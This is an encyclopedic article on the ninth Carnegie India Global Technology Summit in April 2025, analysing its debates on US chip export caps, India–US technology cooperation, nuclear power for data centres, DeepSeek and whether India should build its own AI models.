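# The "Sambhavna" edition of Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit and its debates on AI and geopolitics

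## The summit, its organisers and its opening message

The Global Technology Summit is a conference on technology and foreign policy that Carnegie India and India's Ministry of External Affairs jointly hold in New Delhi. Carnegie India is the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. The ninth summit took place on 10–12 April 2025. Its theme was "Sambhavna", a Hindi word for possibilities.

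Speakers discussed artificial intelligence (AI) as well as trade, space, medicines, nuclear power and data protection. On AI, they mainly debated India's access to advanced chips and computing power, open models after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the international AI summit that India was preparing to host. The organisers later published recommendations, which are not binding on any government.

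### Dates and format

The Sambhavna summit, the ninth in the series, took place in April 2025, though some listings wrongly file it under 2024. Firstpost's *Global technology summit 2022* (2022) places the seventh summit in November 2022, and Carnegie Endowment's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) dates the eighth to 4–6 December 2023. The error may have arisen because the web address of the organisers' event page, Carnegie Endowment's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), contains the date December 2024.

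In 2024 the series held only a smaller event, the first Innovation Dialogue, in Bengaluru on 8–9 October. More than 170 participants from nineteen countries discussed AI, digital public infrastructure and technology partnerships, mostly in closed workshops. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024) says the organisers left Delhi to reach engineers, start-ups and investors and to go into more technical detail. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) announces the tenth summit for 2–4 December 2026.

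The Sambhavna summit held its public sessions at the Oberoi hotel on 11 and 12 April. *Report 2025* (2025), Carnegie India's official account of the event, also lists eight closed-door discussions. Five took place on 10 April and covered AI infrastructure, India's coming AI summit, digital public infrastructure, the supply of pharmaceutical ingredients and civil nuclear power. The other three covered the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, geopolitics, and AI in farming. The discussions on AI infrastructure and pharmaceuticals were "Track 1.5" meetings between India and the United States, meaning unofficial talks among serving officials, companies and outside experts. On 9 April Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on relations with Europe, also held a private forum for Indian, European and American officials.

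Carnegie India counted ninety-eight speakers, more than 180 participants in the closed meetings and 2,002 people attending in person, the most of any summit in the series. The day before the public sessions, IANS's *Global Technology Summit* (2025) had announced more than 150 speakers and over forty public sessions. The published agenda lists twenty-six public sessions, excluding the welcomes and farewells, so the earlier figures either included the closed meetings or were too optimistic.

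Indian speakers return to digital public infrastructure (DPI) whenever they discuss AI. DPI means shared digital systems on which governments and firms build their own services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, a national digital identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and founding chairman of the authority behind Aadhaar, described such systems at the summit as "rails" that any business can run on. Other countries have their own, such as Brazil's payment system PIX. Morocco, which drew on the Indian model, has enrolled 22 million people in a digital identity system since 2022. The foreign ministry therefore sees DPI as something India can offer other developing countries. But participants in the forum of 9 April noted that some governments hesitate to adopt anything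 that looks like an "India model", and that the European Union worries about data protection.

The speakers met at an unsettled time for trade and AI policy. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January and had just announced tariffs on most of the world, then paused most of them while keeping those on China. One panel was titled *"Tariffied" World*. Before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the number of advanced AI chips that India and most other countries could import. In February, Trump and Narendra Modi had announced TRUST, a new programme of technology cooperation. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, showing that a Chinese firm with limited access to the best chips could come close to the American leaders. At the Paris AI summit in February, which India co-hosted, about sixty countries had signed a joint statement,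 but the United States had declined to.

### Sponsors and speakers

The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, were the summit's "philanthropy partner". The eleven "summit partners" were Meta, Salesforce, Google, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services, LinkedIn, Mastercard, IBM, SAP, Qualcomm and Amazon. All except Qualcomm had at least one speaker in the public sessions. On the panel *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, four of the seven speakers worked for summit partners, and a fifth came from the EkStep Foundation, one of the summit's "knowledge partners".

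Carnegie India's *Technology and Society* lists Nilekani's own philanthropy and the drug company Biocon among the funders of the organisation's year-round work on technology. Nilekani gave a keynote address at the summit, and Biocon's chief executive sat on the panel about TRUST.

Critics questioned Carnegie's funding years before this summit. In about 2017, the journalist Urvashi Sarkar wrote in The Wire, an Indian news site, about Ashley Tellis, a Carnegie scholar who had argued that India should buy American fighter aircraft. Carnegie's annual report for 2016 listed as donors Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, and Tata Sons, whose group had agreed to build the aircraft with Lockheed in India. Tellis replied that he had reached his conclusions years before either company gave Carnegie money. Carnegie India's managing director at the time added that its scholars never submit work to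 donors for approval. Sarkar also quoted the defence journalist Ajai Shukla, who called foreign think tanks in India a lobbying tool for commercial interests.

That dispute concerned fighter aircraft, and its lesson for the Sambhavna summit is limited. Carnegie's standing answer, printed under its publications, is that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". That covers what scholars write, but the issue at a conference is who gets to speak. Nothing in the agenda proves that a sponsor bought a place on a panel, and any organiser of an AI panel in Delhi would have wanted Microsoft and Google on it. But panellists' agreement on, for example, lighter export controls or regulation is weaker evidence for those policies when most of the panellists work for firms that would gain from both.

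### Jaishankar's address

Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, knew that the theme sounded odd during a trade war. Friends in the West had called it "strange" and "unreal", he wrote in ThePrint's *At the Global Technology Summit, realism meets imagination*. He replied that a world in upheaval gives India a chance to carry out reforms it has long put off. He added that the organisers had chosen to discuss the promise of AI and not only its risks. The agenda reflects that choice, as the only public session with AI's risks in its title was about cybersecurity.

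S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, opened the public sessions on 11 April with an address and then answered Chaudhuri's questions. He began with a joke about two Ts, technology and tariffs, then described how the positions of three powers had changed.

Jaishankar began with the United States. The Tribune's *"US has fundamentally changed its approach to engaging the world," EAM Jaishankar* (2025) quotes him as saying that the country had "fundamentally changed its approach to engaging the world". He said the consequences would be especially deep for technology, which was now a large part of Trump's programme to "make America great again". That link had been much less clear in Trump's first term. The second change was China's advance, which he thought was more a gradual process than a series of dramatic events. StratNews Global's *Two Ts, One Planet* (2025) reports that he gave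 DeepSeek as an example. In his account, Europe had fared worst of the three. Five years earlier it had balanced its relations with Washington, Moscow and Beijing better than anyone, but now all three were under strain.

In the conversation afterwards, Jaishankar argued that sharp rivalry between the United States and China is bad for a country like India, but so is close collaboration between them if India ends up on the wrong side of it. He called this a "Goldilocks problem", according to The Tribune's *Jaishankar highlights interplay between trade and tech at 9th Global Tech Summit*, and did not expect the two powers to settle on something in between. Governments used to be able to keep a purchase or an investment separate from defence, but he said, "Nothing is only trade anymore." It follows that choosing a supplier of telecoms equipment or AI means choosing a long-term partner. Jaishankar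 wanted India to pick such partners carefully, insist on "trusted & transparent digital practices", and look mainly to the West, where he saw more room for growth than in India's ties with countries to its east.

He was not sentimental about the chief partner, the United States. He said the Trump administration had its opinion of India and "frankly we have our view of them", as quoted in The Morung Express' *India ready for urgent trade talks amid tough US stance*.

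He was hopeful about India. He said the country was advancing in DPI, semiconductors and space, and had a growing number of start-ups, and he thought it could skip stages that richer economies had gone through one by one. He also linked technology to energy. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047 and would have to amend its liability law before foreign suppliers were confident enough to take part. His hopes rested above all on people and data. He said the movement of skilled workers had become more important to diplomats, and that if data is the new oil, one ought to ask who consumes it and where the refineries are.

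That last question is a good one, but awkward for his own case. Jaishankar saw possibilities for India "if the world is much more talent-centric and data-centric", and his argument depends heavily on that condition. India has plenty of engineers and an enormous online population. But training and running AI models also takes chips and electricity, and a country that has data without the means to process it ends up exporting it raw. In April 2025, India's supply of the best chips depended on decisions in Washington.

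### Goyal on Chinese investment

Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, was blunter about India's distrust of China. "Nor are we encouraging any significant investment coming in from China at all," he said. The Deccan Herald reported the remark as made at "an event" in Delhi, but India Seatrade News reported that he said it at the summit, and the organisers' summary of his session is consistent with the quotation. Since April 2020, investors from any country that shares a land border with India had needed government approval, whatever the industry, under a rule widely understood to be aimed at China.

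Goyal gave two reasons for keeping the restriction on Chinese investment. Very little Chinese money had come to India even when it was allowed, so India lost little by restricting it. Other countries had also admitted China to the World Trade Organization in the hope that it would behave better, and he thought it had not. He said India preferred to tie its economy to developed countries on terms of reciprocity and trust. If Beijing kept its engineers at home in retaliation, he said, Indian engineers would find their own solutions.

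The official figures seem to support the first reason, since China accounted for only $2.5 billion, or 0.37 per cent, of the foreign equity that India received between April 2000 and March 2024. But a national total is a poor guide to investment in technology. Bhandari (2026), in *India's Press Note 3 Gamble*, cites a study which found that eighteen of India's thirty "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) in 2020 had a Chinese investor. The rule also held up global funds with only a small Chinese stake, some of which waited more than a year for an answer. It did not address imports, and India's trade deficit with China grew from $85 billion in 2023–24 to $99.2 billion a year later. Speakers on the summit's closing panel the next day also challenged Goyal's position, recommending a "reset" with China that would include cooperation in manufacturing and technology.

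"At the moment, that is the policy," Goyal had said. The Indian cabinet changed it eleven months later, on 10 March 2026, allowing investors to come in without prior approval if owners from the neighbouring countries hold no more than 10 per cent and have no control. It also set a sixty-day limit for deciding on investment proposals. Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, considers the threshold modest but doubts that much technology will arrive with the money. Even a small shareholder may get an observer's seat on the board and see the company's plans. American regulators may also be suspicious of an Indian AI start-up with a Chinese investor when it looks for partners in the United States.

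### The reliability of the record

Both ministers spoke in public and several outlets quoted them, so there is little doubt about what they said. The coverage is less clearly independent, because the news agency ANI, the website ThePrint and the broadcaster Asianet were all partners of the summit. ANI wrote both of the Tribune articles on Jaishankar, and *Jaishankar highlights US-China shifts at Carnegie Summit* (Iyer, 2025) carried ANI's account for Asianet, so all three articles rely on a single source. StratNews Global used its own writer, who wrongly attributed JD Vance's speeches in Munich and Paris to Kamala Harris.

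It is harder to tell who said what on the panels. In the official report, Carnegie India usually attributes views to unnamed "panelists" or "experts", so readers can't distinguish a remark by a minister's adviser from one by a sponsor's lobbyist. Where a session had a single guest, the agenda gives the name. For the other sessions, readers have to check the recordings, which the organisers put online. The closed-door talks were off the record and have no recordings, only a one-paragraph summary of each by the organisers. When the organisers report "strong support" for a policy in these summaries, nobody outside the room can tell how many people supported it or whom they worked for.

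The report also shows signs of haste. Its summary of one panel refers to "a potential new Trump administration", nearly three months after the inauguration. One page gives the three media partners' online views as 592,043, but the separate figures on the previous page add up to about 1.62 million. The last page still has a line of random letters in the space for a title.

"Policy Pathways", the report's chapter of recommendations, puts the conclusions of several sessions, including some on AI, under the wrong headings. The conclusions of the DeepSeek panel, including advice that India expand its own computing capacity and back promising AI start-ups, appear under "Safeguarding Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructure". Those of the infrastructure roundtable, including a proposal for an Indian cyber command, appear under "Demystifying DeepSeek". Those of the panel on AI and cybersecurity appear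 under the first of two headings on the future of DPI. The session summaries later in the report have the right titles, so readers can use them to match the recommendations to their sessions.

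## Chips, export controls and the India–US roadmap

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), so the US government has a large say in who gets them. Engineers call the computing power these chips supply "compute". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 13 January 2025, required a licence to export the best GPUs to any country but exempted some buyers. Speakers at the Sambhavna summit criticised these limits in April, before the 15 May compliance date and while the new administration could still change them.

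### How the rule worked

The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers. The first consisted of the United States and eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The third consisted of China and other countries under an American arms embargo, where the existing strict controls stayed in place. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, fell into the second tier by default.

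A buyer in the second tier could get chips by several routes, each with its own limit. The Bureau set most of these limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. The table shows these limits as numbers of H100s, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies used in 2024.

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
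| Individual licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Individual licences, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP for the whole country | 100,000 |
| Approval as a "national validated end user" | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approval as a "universal validated end user" (first-tier companies only) | 7 per cent of the company's AI compute in any one second-tier country | Depends on the company |

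American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google would have used the last route. Under the 7 per cent limit, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in India. It would also have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and place no more than a quarter outside the first tier.

### 50,000 chips or 17,000

A chip's TPP is the number of trillion operations per second that its maker advertises, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 TPP. The country cap of 790 million TPP therefore equals about 50,000 H100s, the figure that critics of the rule usually quoted.

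The cap came up at the Track 1.5 meeting on AI infrastructure that Carnegie India held on 10 April. An executive from an American chip company expected India to reach it soon, according to *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025). Demand was growing for newer chips to run AI agents and large-scale inference (using a trained model to answer queries). The executive said the limit for those chips would be roughly 17,000.

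The formula broadly supports this. A limit of 17,000 implies a chip of about 46,500 TPP, three times the H100's rating. Nvidia's B200, its main new product at the time, comes to about 36,000 TPP, so the limit for India would have been about 22,000 chips. The B300, which Nvidia had announced in March, would have lowered the limit to below 15,000.

By the rule's measure, 17,000 of the newer chips do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so India would have lost no compute by buying the smaller number. The cap was a problem because it was fixed until the end of 2027 while demand kept rising.

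Chaudhuri and Mohanty give the 7 per cent limit as a second reason why India would soon breach the cap, but this seems to be a misreading. The Bureau planned to count only chips sold under individual licences towards the country cap, and approved cloud companies would not have needed such licences. The 7 per cent limit might have restrained a company that wanted to put much of its compute in India, but that company's chips would not have reduced the 50,000 available to other buyers.

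A better objection for India was that an Indian company could have met every security condition and still not been allowed to catch up. The Bureau explained that it had set the limits for national validated companies to keep their clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models.

### What the Track 1.5 meeting asked for

Under TRUST, the Indian and US governments promised a roadmap for building "U.S.-origin AI infrastructure" in India, and the meeting's participants were to suggest what it should include. TRUST had succeeded the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which Biden and Modi announced in May 2022, though Carnegie India dates it to 2021.

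According to Chaudhuri and Mohanty, participants accepted the rule's aims of stopping chip smuggling and keeping AI training infrastructure from moving to hostile countries. But they wanted Washington to set each country's cap by its population, use of AI and "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted simpler paperwork, arguing that most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against smuggling.

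A population test was a reasonable request and would have suited India, the world's most populous country. Friendliness is harder to measure, and India's allowance would have depended on how the US government viewed India at the time. The argument for simpler paperwork relied on companies' own assurances about their safeguards, but the paperwork was heavy. A licence application needed a firm purchase order, and licences generally lapsed after a year. An approved company from the first tier had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. The recommendations omit the quickest remedy in the rule, which was for the Indian government to offer security assurances and ask for its cap to be doubled.

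Most of the other proposals concerned obstacles within India. Companies complained of poor electricity distribution, too few sources of power and caps on their use of green energy. Participants suggested geothermal power, imports of American natural gas and special zones with stable transmission. They wanted the state-owned manufacturer Bharat Heavy Electricals to make more transformers, which were scarce. They also wanted a list of trusted suppliers for the power sector, like the one India has for telecoms.

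Participants asked Indian public banks to lend for high-end GPUs and the US Development Finance Corporation to fund data centres. They also proposed a venture capital network and a single office to approve both data centres and energy projects. Companies objected to draft Indian rules that could require some personal data to stay in the country. They preferred a certificate that an AI system was fit for its purpose to a requirement to disclose training data. Participants also backed American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

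Several of these requests would have moved costs or risks from American companies to the Indian state. Public banks that lend against GPUs, for instance, hold collateral that quickly loses value as new chips appear. The published account gives no costs, so it is hard to tell which proposals would have been worth the money.

India has since acted on some of the same problems. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers from Indian data centres. However, the final data protection rules of November 2025 kept the government's power to make large companies store certain personal data in India. Investment also grew quickly. Google announced plans in October 2025 to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India.

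### Chhabra's defence, and the end of the rule

The rule had one defender on the summit's public stage, identified in the Carnegie Endowment programme as Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. Chhabra said the rule was mainly meant to stop China from getting advanced compute through third countries. It also reflected worries about subsidised AI infrastructure in the Gulf, where cheap energy and state money might attract data centres that would otherwise be built in the United States. He denied that the rule was meant to hold India back.

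The text supports him on China, citing reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. The percentage limits on cloud companies also fit his account of the Gulf, since they would have stopped any company from moving most of its compute to one cheap location. But the Bureau gave every second-tier country the same default cap, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Iceland, with fewer than 400,000. The Indian complaint was mostly about the rule's effects, while Chhabra was answering a charge about the motives behind it.

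Chhabra was also defending his own work. Aspen Security Forum's short biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls. The programme listed only his former government post. By 2 December 2025 he was head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, the title he used in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. These sources don't date his move, so it is unclear whether he already worked there in April. Anthropic had an interest in the debate. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that the company wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep export controls on chips.

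The administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the Bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The Bureau said it acted because the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia, Microsoft and several governments had campaigned against the rule for months, and nothing links its end to the meeting in Delhi.

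India's cap disappeared altogether, which was more than participants at the meeting had asked for. The Gulf states gained faster, as Trump visited the region that same week and announced plans for large data centres with American chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The withdrawal left the controls of 2022 and 2023 in place. These require a licence for exports to China and a list of other countries, and for sales to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate. India is not on the list. Washington has since relaxed its policy towards China too, and agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. But India has no guarantee that a cap will not return. American policy can change quickly. In 2026 the White House put export controls on Anthropic after what Politico, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls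 on Anthropic*, called a "whirlwind 24 hours".

### Semiconductors and the TRUST panel

A separate panel discussed TRUST as a whole. The speakers included John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies; Sushil Pal, a senior official at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY); and Ashley Tellis of Carnegie. According to Carnegie India, the panellists wanted fewer non-tariff barriers, better public procurement and more money for research. They also wanted Washington to address India's worries about export controls, so that cooperation on AI would be "a two-way exchange".

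The panel's main example of success was a plant that the American company Micron was building in Gujarat. Micron had announced it in June 2023, long before TRUST existed, with the Indian authorities paying most of the cost. The plant opened in February 2026. It assembles and tests memory chips that Micron makes elsewhere, which brings jobs and experience but does little for India's supply of GPUs. The panellists said that India needed a much broader chip industry.

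TRUST soon ran into the trade dispute between the two countries. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. In December it launched Pax Silica, a declaration by friendly countries on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. India was not among the first signatories.

Relations improved in February 2026, when the two governments published a framework for a trade deal that promised more trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. India also signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. These steps served the aims of the Track 1.5 meeting, but they resulted from trade talks and Washington's wider supply-chain policy. Neither document guarantees India a specific number of chips.

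### Power and nuclear liability

Data centres need electricity day and night, which is one reason AI companies have become interested in nuclear power. At the summit, American and Indian participants in a closed session on nuclear cooperation discussed using it to support AI infrastructure. They saw India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010, particularly section 17(b), as the main obstacle. In most countries, only the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident. Section 17(b) allowed the operator to recover the money from a supplier whose equipment was faulty, and foreign reactor makers were unwilling to accept that risk.

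Participants wanted India to bring the act into line with international practice and gradually let private companies into the industry. They also called for more trained staff, a stronger safety culture and longer-term loans. They put much of their hope in small modular reactors, which factories would build to a standard design. Carnegie India's summary calls these reactors "critical for India's energy and AI goals".

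Participants in that day's Track 1.5 meeting on AI infrastructure were less hopeful. They thought small reactors cost too much and would take six or seven years to build, which ruled them out in the near term. Both groups may have been right, since they were considering different periods. But anyone who proposes nuclear reform as an answer to AI's current power shortage still has to explain where the electricity will come from until the reactors are ready.

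In December 2025, sooner than many had expected, India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaced the liability act and the older Atomic Energy Act. Private companies may now build and run nuclear plants under licence. An operator can claim against a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. In its February 2025 budget, the government had already promised to amend both acts, so the reform did not originate at the summit.

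The new act removes the obstacle that most concerned participants in the closed session. The clause on suppliers reflected India's memory of the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned factory in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people and left victims with little compensation. But with suppliers largely protected, more of the cost of a serious accident would fall on operators, the state and the victims. If the Track 1.5 estimate is correct, a small reactor ordered soon after the act passed would start producing power in about 2032. Until then, India's new data centres will depend mainly on a grid that still gets most of its electricity from coal.

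### India's own supply of GPUs

The Indian government was also assembling compute through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme launched in March 2024 that funds computing, datasets and AI models. The government owns few of the chips. Private cloud providers offer them at prices it subsidises for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, told the summit that the Mission had deployed 15,000 GPUs. The total reached about 38,000 by late 2025, through MeitY's own tenders, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000.

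The chip executive at the Track 1.5 meeting was probably right that the Diffusion Rule's cap would soon have constrained India. If all 58,000 GPUs were as powerful as H100s and had arrived after the rule took effect, they would have exceeded the country cap even without private imports. The actual pool includes weaker chips, however, and approved companies could have imported more outside the cap.

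India is still far from having enough compute to compete with the leading AI companies. Under the rule, one validated company could have held the equivalent of 270,000 H100s in India by the end of 2026, an amount the Bureau of Industry and Security considered one generation behind the frontier. The Mission's 58,000 GPUs would be about a fifth of that, and many users share them. Money now limits India more than American export law does. The Mission's budget is about $1.2 billion over five years, less than a tenth of what Google plans to spend in Visakhapatnam.

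## Open models and whether India should build its own

India's shortage of chips would matter less if a good model could be made cheaply, and in January 2025 DeepSeek seemed to have made one. The company, owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a hard American mathematics competition for school students, against 79.2 per cent for o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could run the model on their own machines and adapt it. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI companies would keep buying so many chips.

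### What DeepSeek's cost figure left out

Most reports said that DeepSeek had spent about $5.6 million. The figure came from the company's technical paper on V3, the model from which it then built R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 for about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weaker version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It calculated the cost by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

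The paper stated that this figure covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and experiments, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. An hourly rent also doesn't show what it costs to own the machines. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion.

Rival companies also accused DeepSeek of "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers. If they were right, another company had paid part of the real cost of DeepSeek's model. Distillation may help a newcomer catch up cheaply, but it can't put the newcomer in the lead.

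Even so, R1 was an impressive piece of engineering, and 2,048 chips is not many. The IndiaAI Mission had about seven times that number in April 2025, though many users shared them. DeepSeek also had an experienced research team and an owner in no hurry to make a profit, both of which were scarcer in India than chips.

In *Global AI's 'DeepSeek Moment'*, a report for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Batra (2025) focused more on who could now use such a model. He argued that AI's economic returns had so far been disappointing, and that a strong model at a fraction of the usual price might change that.

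### The panel on DeepSeek

The Sambhavna summit held a panel on DeepSeek on 11 April. Three of the five speakers were Shikoh Gitau, who runs the Kenyan technology company Qhala; Amith Singhee, who directs IBM's research in India; and Mihir Goyal, an engineer at Wadhwani AI, a non-profit that builds tools for health and farming. The other two had security backgrounds. Raj Shukla is a retired general, and Arvind Gupta, director of the Vivekananda International Foundation, is a former deputy national security adviser of India. Carnegie India summarises the discussion without attributing views to individual speakers.

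The panellists thought R1 had shown that a country with a small budget, local talent and limited compute could build a competitive model, and noted that people in Africa had celebrated it for that reason. They recommended that India judge AI systems by their real-world effects instead of their benchmark scores, and do more to educate users and reduce bias. They wanted the government to overhaul the IndiaAI Mission, fund it adequately and remove bureaucratic obstacles. They also wanted civilian and military researchers to collaborate more closely so that the armed forces would adopt AI faster.

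The advice to look past benchmarks was sound, although R1 became famous for its benchmark scores. A tool that helps a health worker find tuberculosis patients is worth more to India than a few extra points on a mathematics test. But usefulness is slower and more expensive to measure, and the published summary doesn't include a method for doing so.

The panel also recommended that India support promising start-ups over the long term, as China does with its "national champions". This lesson from China is doubtful, because the panellists had also observed that China promotes a wide range of models from many companies, while the United States relies on a handful of rich ones. DeepSeek is a poor example of a champion too. It was a hedge fund's side project in 2023, and an Indian government choosing companies to support that year would probably have passed it over. The summit's own programme, published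 by the Carnegie Endowment, attributes DeepSeek's freedom to do basic research to the hedge fund's money.

### Nilekani's argument for using models

Nandan Nilekani had spoken earlier that day, under the title *AI: A Reality Check*. He thought the excitement about AI was unprecedented, and he began his argument with trust. Older software was predictable, he argued, but people now intend to let machines make decisions, and they forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In his example, reported in Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI*, people accept hundreds of thousands of road deaths as a fact of life, but if a driverless car kills one person, its maker goes "back to the drawing board for two years".

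From this he concluded that consumer chatbots spread easily because users put up with an occasional wrong answer. Adoption is harder for companies, because they put their brand behind what they tell customers and an error rate of even 1 or 2 per cent does damage. It is hardest for governments, because ministries guard their territory and do not share the data that AI needs.

The car example is fair. In October 2023 a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

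Nilekani nevertheless expected India to adopt AI faster than the ten to fifteen years he thought normal. Thanks to DPI, Indians already use their phones for payments and official business. He expected services to expand from Hindi and English to every major Indian language, and from typing to voice and video. He therefore thought developers should choose narrow, well-defined uses that add to people's skills. He predicted that India would become the "AI use capital of the world". On the lack of an Indian DeepSeek, Business Today's *'India won't lag behind in AI...'* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We should not be losing sleep because somebody has not built any AI models."

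In making this argument, he overlooks his own distinction between AI and earlier technology, which he describes as "deterministic, predictable" in ThePrint's *India's technological growth over past 15 years will enable faster AI adoption* (2025). UPI fits that description because a payment either goes through or fails, and the user knows which. But a chatbot that advises a farmer on pesticide can be wrong without anyone noticing until the crop dies. DPI gives such a service a way to identify and reach its users, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate, and it hasn't made ministries share data.

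Nilekani also has a commercial interest in the debate, since Infosys makes money by installing other companies' technology. But he supports Indian AI research too. His philanthropy has paid for a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that builds open tools and datasets for Indian languages.

### What one rupee buys

Nilekani said that success in India would depend on a price of "one rupee per inference", or one rupee per query. Companies price their models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A rupee was worth 1.16 cents in April 2025, at about 86 rupees to the dollar, and 1.11 cents by December 2025, at about 90. The table divides those amounts by the list prices for output, the text that a model writes.

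| Model | Date of price | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for one rupee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | April 2025 | $60.00 | 190 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | April 2025 | $10.00 | 1,160 |
| DeepSeek R1 | April 2025 | $2.19 | 5,300 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | April 2025 | $0.40 | 29,000 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $14.00 | 790 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | $0.42 | 26,500 |

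At 90 rupees to the dollar, any model that charges less than about $11 per million tokens can write a 1,000-token answer for under a rupee. So when Nilekani spoke, an ordinary answer of a few hundred words already cost less than a rupee, unless it came from one of the most expensive models. DeepSeek's price then fell by four-fifths in eight months, while the price of OpenAI's main model rose.

Real services cost more than this. The table excludes the text a model reads, which companies also charge for. R1 often writes several thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers, so a hard question could use up the whole rupee. The voice services Nilekani has in mind must also turn speech into text and back. And many models split Indian scripts into more tokens per word than English, so the same answer costs more in Tamil.

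He returned to the subject at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where he said that a query costing 500 rupees "won't work". *Why Open Networks, DPIs Are Key to Scaling Social Impact* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), which reports the remark, puts the cost of a request that needs a GPU at $0.001 to $0.01 or more. That is roughly 9 to 90 paise, so most single questions now meet his target, though an AI agent that works for an hour on one task may not.

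A low price per query can still add up to a large bill. If a billion Indians each asked one question a day at one rupee, the total would be 365 billion rupees a year, or about $4 billion. That is more than three times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, and Nilekani did not say who would pay.

### The case for Indian models

Some people in the industry thought Nilekani was giving bad advice. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American search company Perplexity, had said in January 2025 that Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models, and that India needed to train models as well as build on existing ones. Engineers learn to train large models mainly by training them, so a country that never tries will not have engineers with that skill when it needs them.

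Language is another reason for India to build its own models. Foreign companies train mostly on English text and have little commercial motive to do well in Odia or Assamese. An Indian developer can design its tokens around Indian scripts, which lowers the cost of answers in those scripts and so serves Nilekani's own target. The last reason is control, since a ministry that depends on a foreign company's service can lose it through a decision India has no say in.

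Two weeks after the summit, the government sided with those who wanted India to build its own models. It chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to develop a large Indian model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. That was twice as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3, and they were better ones. Sarvam's first release, in May 2025, disappointed many people because the company had adapted a French open-weight model. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and it later published the weights. BharatGen, a government-funded group of universities, presented a smaller model for India's twenty-two official languages.

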